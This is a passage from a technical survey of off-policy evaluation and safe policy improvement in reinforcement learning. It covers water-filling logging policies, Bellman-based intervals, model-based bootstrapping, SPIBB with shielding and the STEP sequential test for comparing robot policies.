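Changing the logging policy can save more data than changing the bound. If the logs came from a policy that picked B 30% of the time, the largest weight in the one-decision example would be 2.7 instead of 8, and the t bound would need about 150 episodes instead of 562. These figures treat the baseline of 0.52 as known. If the team estimates it from the same logs with a paired difference, the t bound would need about 200 episodes instead of 510.

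The risk is that B may be worse than A. If B succeeds only 30% of the time, the policy that chooses B in 30% of episodes has a success rate of 44%, compared with 48% for the current policy, so 200 episodes of extra exploration would produce about eight fewer successes.

A team that knows nothing about B can limit its exploration using the requirement in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021). The logging policy must earn at least a fraction α of what the current policy earns, for every possible set of average rewards between 0 and 1. Every action must therefore keep at least α times its current probability, because otherwise the requirement fails when that action is the only one that earns anything.

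Companies often meet such a requirement by sending a fraction α of traffic to the current policy and spreading the rest evenly over all actions. Zhu and Kveton show that this is wasteful and propose "water-filling" instead, which multiplies all the current probabilities by α, then gives the freed probability to the rarest actions first until it runs out. For example, suppose the current policy takes three actions with probabilities 10%, 30% and 60%, and α is 0.8. Multiplying by α gives 8%, 24% and 48%, which frees 20%. Water-filling uses 16% to raise the first action to 24%, then splits the remaining 4% between the first two, so the final probabilities are 26%, 26% and 48%.

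| Logging policy | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% current policy, 20% uniform | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| As much uniform exploration as the requirement allows | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

All three satisfy the requirement, but water-filling collects 77% more examples of the rarest action than the common practice does. A proof shows that no policy meeting the requirement gives the rarest action a higher probability than water-filling does.

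In the small example, water-filling raises B's share of episodes from 10% to 28% at α = 0.8, but only to 14.5% at α = 0.95. If the team knows from earlier data that A succeeds at most 55% of the time and B at least 40%, it can pick B in about 28% of episodes even at α = 0.95.

Water-filling is designed to estimate every action well, which suits a team that has not yet chosen a target policy. A team that has chosen one should explore the actions on which the target and current policies differ. For the paired test in the small example, the best logging policy picks B about 54% of the time and needs about 160 episodes, only a fifth fewer than the policy that picks B 30% of the time.

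### Ratios of visits instead of products of ratios

When new logs are too expensive to collect, the team can make stronger assumptions instead. If it assumes the Markov property, as in double reinforcement learning, it can replace the product of action ratios with a ratio of visits. This ratio compares how often the target policy reaches a situation and takes an action there with how often the behaviour policy does.

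The plug-in estimator has the same advantage without computing the ratios explicitly. For each step, situation and action, it averages the logged reward plus the estimated value of the situation that followed, working backwards from the end of the episode. Write $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. According to *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, the estimator's variance with $n$ trajectories is, in large samples,

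$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_b\left[\left(\frac{d_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)}{d_t^b(s_t,a_t)}\right)^2\operatorname{Var}\big(r_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big)\right].$$

The squared ratios add up over the steps instead of multiplying. With ten decisions per episode, the sum is 13.6, and the original target policy has an even chance of passing with about 19 episodes. Per-decision importance sampling needs 170 million episodes for the same chance. The 19 episodes contain 190 decisions, close to the 187 that the one-decision example needs with a perfect doubly robust model.

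The estimator doesn't use the logged action probabilities. It relies on the Markov property, and on the logs covering every combination of step, situation and action that the target policy can reach. If the Markov property fails, the estimate can favor a worse policy. Suppose each use of B tires the user, so that every earlier B in the episode lowers B's success rate by five percentage points, and the logged situation doesn't include this. The logs contain few repeated uses of B, so B appears to succeed about 68% of the time. The target policy's estimated value is 6.42 successes per episode, but its true value is 5.16, slightly below the current policy's 5.18. Importance sampling with full products would still be right on average, because it weights each complete history.

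If there are too many situations to count visits, the team can assume that the value is a weighted sum of known features of the situation and action. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error under this assumption by a term proportional to $\sqrt{C\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, plus smaller terms, where $C$ measures how well the logs cover the target policy. In the one-decision example with a separate feature for each action, $C$ is 6.44, the same as the mean squared weight. With a single feature shared by both actions, $C$ falls to 1, but the model can no longer distinguish A from B and its estimate settles at 0.52. The features therefore reduce the data needed only if the value really is a weighted sum of them. The theorem shows what drives the error, but a team couldn't use its bound in a safety test because it leaves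 the constant and the minimum sample size unspecified.

### Intervals from the Bellman equation

A different approach looks for every value function that is compatible with the logs and takes the lowest value among them as the bound. The true function $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its average reward plus the discounted average value of what follows under the target policy. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turn this into an interval in three steps:

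1. For a candidate function $Q$ and each logged transition $i$, compute the discrepancy $e_i=r_i+\gamma V_Q(s_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)$, where $V_Q$ averages $Q$ over the target policy's actions.
2. Combine the discrepancies into the loss $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}e_i\,K_{ij}\,e_j$, where $K_{ij}$ measures how similar two situation-action pairs are.
3. Keep every function whose loss is below a threshold, and report the lowest starting value among them.

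The loss multiplies discrepancies from different transitions because squaring each one would penalise even the true $Q$ for the environment's randomness. The method needs no action probabilities or products of ratios, but it does need limits on the rewards and a class of functions that contains the true $Q$. Too large a class makes the bound loose, but one that is too small can produce a bound above the true value.

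Feng and colleagues report tight intervals on several control benchmarks. The threshold in their general theorem is much less encouraging. For rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and similarities up to $K_{\max}$, it is about

$$\frac{8K_{\max}r_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The function that is zero everywhere has a loss of at most $K_{\max}r_{\max}^2$. Until the threshold falls below that value, the method can't rule out the zero function or guarantee a lower bound above zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 5%, getting the threshold that low takes about 2.4 million transitions, so a team should calculate the threshold for its own problem before relying on the method.

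A 2020 method by Jiang and Huang also gives upper and lower limits on a policy's value, but Feng and colleagues point out that it ignores the randomness of the data. Its interval therefore can't guarantee an error probability of at most δ without further work.

### Resampling with a learned model

In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) combine the ordinary bootstrap with a model of the environment. They resample the logged trajectories, fit a model to each resample, simulate the target policy in each model, and take the 5th percentile of the simulated values as the lower bound. They found that this needed far less data than importance sampling on two test problems.

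The model can be wrong for two reasons. The log may lack some situation-action pairs, in which case the team can fill the gap with pessimistic guesses. The type of model may also be unable to represent the real environment, and then the error remains however much data the team collects. Hanna, Stone and Niekum limit the size of the error by

$$2L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} ,$$

where $L$ is the episode length and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's episodes are from the real ones under the target policy. For ten steps with rewards up to 1, a divergence of just 0.01 gives a limit of 2.8, twice the gap the team is trying to certify. They accordingly advise against subtracting this limit from the bound and use it only to recognise problems where models are risky.

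Their second method bootstraps the weighted doubly robust estimate, which is accurate in large samples even if the model is wrong, but again requires importance weights and action probabilities. To save computing time, they fitted one model to all the trajectories and reused it for every resample, so the spread of the results doesn't include uncertainty in the model.

The 2026 tabular method also fits one model, but uses it to generate new logs under the behaviour policy and applies the plug-in estimator to each log. The method can combine fragments of different episodes, so it doesn't need complete trajectories. It assumes a finite number of situations, the Markov property and full coverage of the target policy.

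On a problem with two situations and ten steps, the method's 95% intervals from 100 trajectories had an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling whole episodes. Both methods' intervals contained the true value in just over 90% of 100 repetitions. Results were worse on Cliff-walking, a grid task with a large penalty for falling off a cliff. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value on that task.

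| Logged trajectories | Model-based bootstrap | Resampling whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 93% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% |
| 200 | 88% | 94% |
| 500 | 95% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 94% |

The narrower intervals therefore contained the true value less often when the log was small, which is when a team would want the method. A likely cause is that a fitted model can't generate a transition that the log doesn't contain. The table counts misses in both directions, so it doesn't show how often a lower bound alone would have been too high.

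### Changing the policy only where the log is dense

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes the current policy only where the log has enough examples. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the current policy, not resampling.) If a situation-action pair appears in the log fewer than $N$ times, where $N$ is a chosen threshold, the action keeps its current probability in that situation. SPIBB gives the rest of the probability in each situation to the action that looks best in a model fitted to the log, choosing only among actions that appear there at least $N$ times.

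In the small example with a threshold of $N$ = 200, a log of 1,000 episodes contains only about 100 uses of B, so SPIBB leaves the policy unchanged. With 3,000 episodes, both actions exceed the threshold, and SPIBB would normally pick B every time. SPIBB builds its own policy, while the safety test evaluates one that the team supplies.

The guarantee is weaker than a certificate against the current policy, because it tolerates a loss of up to ζ:

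$$\Pr\big(V(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge V(b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

A sufficient threshold, with $|S|$ situations, $|A|$ actions and values no larger than $V_{\max}$, is

$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta} .$$

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) prints ζ without the square, but a count has no units, so ζ must be squared to match $V_{\max}^2$. For 64 situations, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, δ = 5% and a tolerated loss of 5% of $V_{\max}$, the formula gives about 83 million examples of each situation-action pair.

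In practice, users choose a small $N$ and calculate the tolerated loss afterwards, which can make the guarantee meaningless. With $N$ = 200 and the same δ and discount factor, the best formula that Engelen and colleagues quote gives a tolerated loss of at least 12 times $V_{\max}$ for any problem with a choice of actions, but no policy can lose more than twice $V_{\max}$. Experiments support SPIBB with such thresholds as a sensible precaution, but it does not certify the new policy.

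Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed by pooling counts. On a slippery grid, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square, so data from all the squares can be used for one estimate. The team must know which probabilities are equal, but not their values. Engelen and colleagues also remove actions whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst outcome of an alternative, which requires no data. With 1,024 repetitions per setting and $N$ = 200, pooling reached the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data on a grid task and on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors.

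Pooling also made the worst runs worse on three of the five test problems, because one wrong estimate then affects many decisions. On rock-paper-scissors, raising $N$ to 1,000 suppressed this effect while keeping most of the saving. According to the paper, every drop stayed within the tolerated loss, but that is weak reassurance when the tolerated loss can exceed the largest possible loss.

A version by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a "shield" that bars dangerous actions. It computes an interval for each transition probability, then the worst-case chance that an action leads to an unsafe situation before the goal is reached. The shield removes actions from both the current and the new policy when this chance is too high. A team using this method has to know which situations are unsafe and which transitions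 are possible.

In 1,000 runs on each of four benchmarks, the shield generally improved both the average result and the average of the ten worst runs when data were scarce. On a Pacman maze with about 118,000 situations, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than a typical run without the shield.

These experiments used count thresholds of 3 to 7. With three examples of an action, the margin on each transition probability is more than 0.7, too wide to prove that a risky action is safe. If no action in a situation passes, the method allows the ones that come closest. An action that can't lead to danger passes without any data, so much of the benefit in small logs probably comes from knowing which transitions are possible.

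### A small trial with a stopping rule

If the remaining uncertainty is about the new policy's real performance and a few failures are tolerable, the new policy can be run directly, without importance weights or models. In the one-decision example, running each policy for 65 episodes gives an even chance of detecting the improvement. This exposes about 45 more users to B than the current policy would, while 200 episodes with the 30% logging policy expose about 40 more. The risks are therefore similar, but the logs from the second approach can also be used to evaluate other policies.

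A trial can stop early if its statistical test allows for repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, STEP, for comparing robot policies by success or failure. The evaluators set the error rate and the maximum number of runs in advance. STEP spreads the error rate evenly over those runs and calculates which success counts justify stopping after each one. It checks the total error in a range of cases where the two policies are equally good, because a false verdict is most likely there. The trial can also stop if the new policy is clearly worse, which limits the harm.

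In simulations, an ordinary test repeated after every trial exceeded the allowed 5% error rate, while STEP stayed within it. The table shows some of the comparisons, the first two on real robots and the other three in a simulator.

| Task | Success rates over all trials | Error rate | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 5% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
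| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 5% | 100 | undecided |
| Putting a spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 1% | 500 | 36 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 1% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube | 0% and 3% | 1% | 500 | 225 |

Setting the maximum number of trials higher than necessary adds few trials to the test. On the towel task, raising the maximum from 50 to 500 increased the number STEP needed from 19 to 23. A test that allows unlimited trials, as the betting bounds do, needed 20 on that task but 192 on the eggplant task, where the policies were closer.

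In the carrot comparison, a difference of eight percentage points was too small for any of the tests to detect after 100 trials of each policy. Direct trials work best when the expected improvement is large, each episode takes little time and money, and a failure does little damage, but they are a poor way to look for rare harms.
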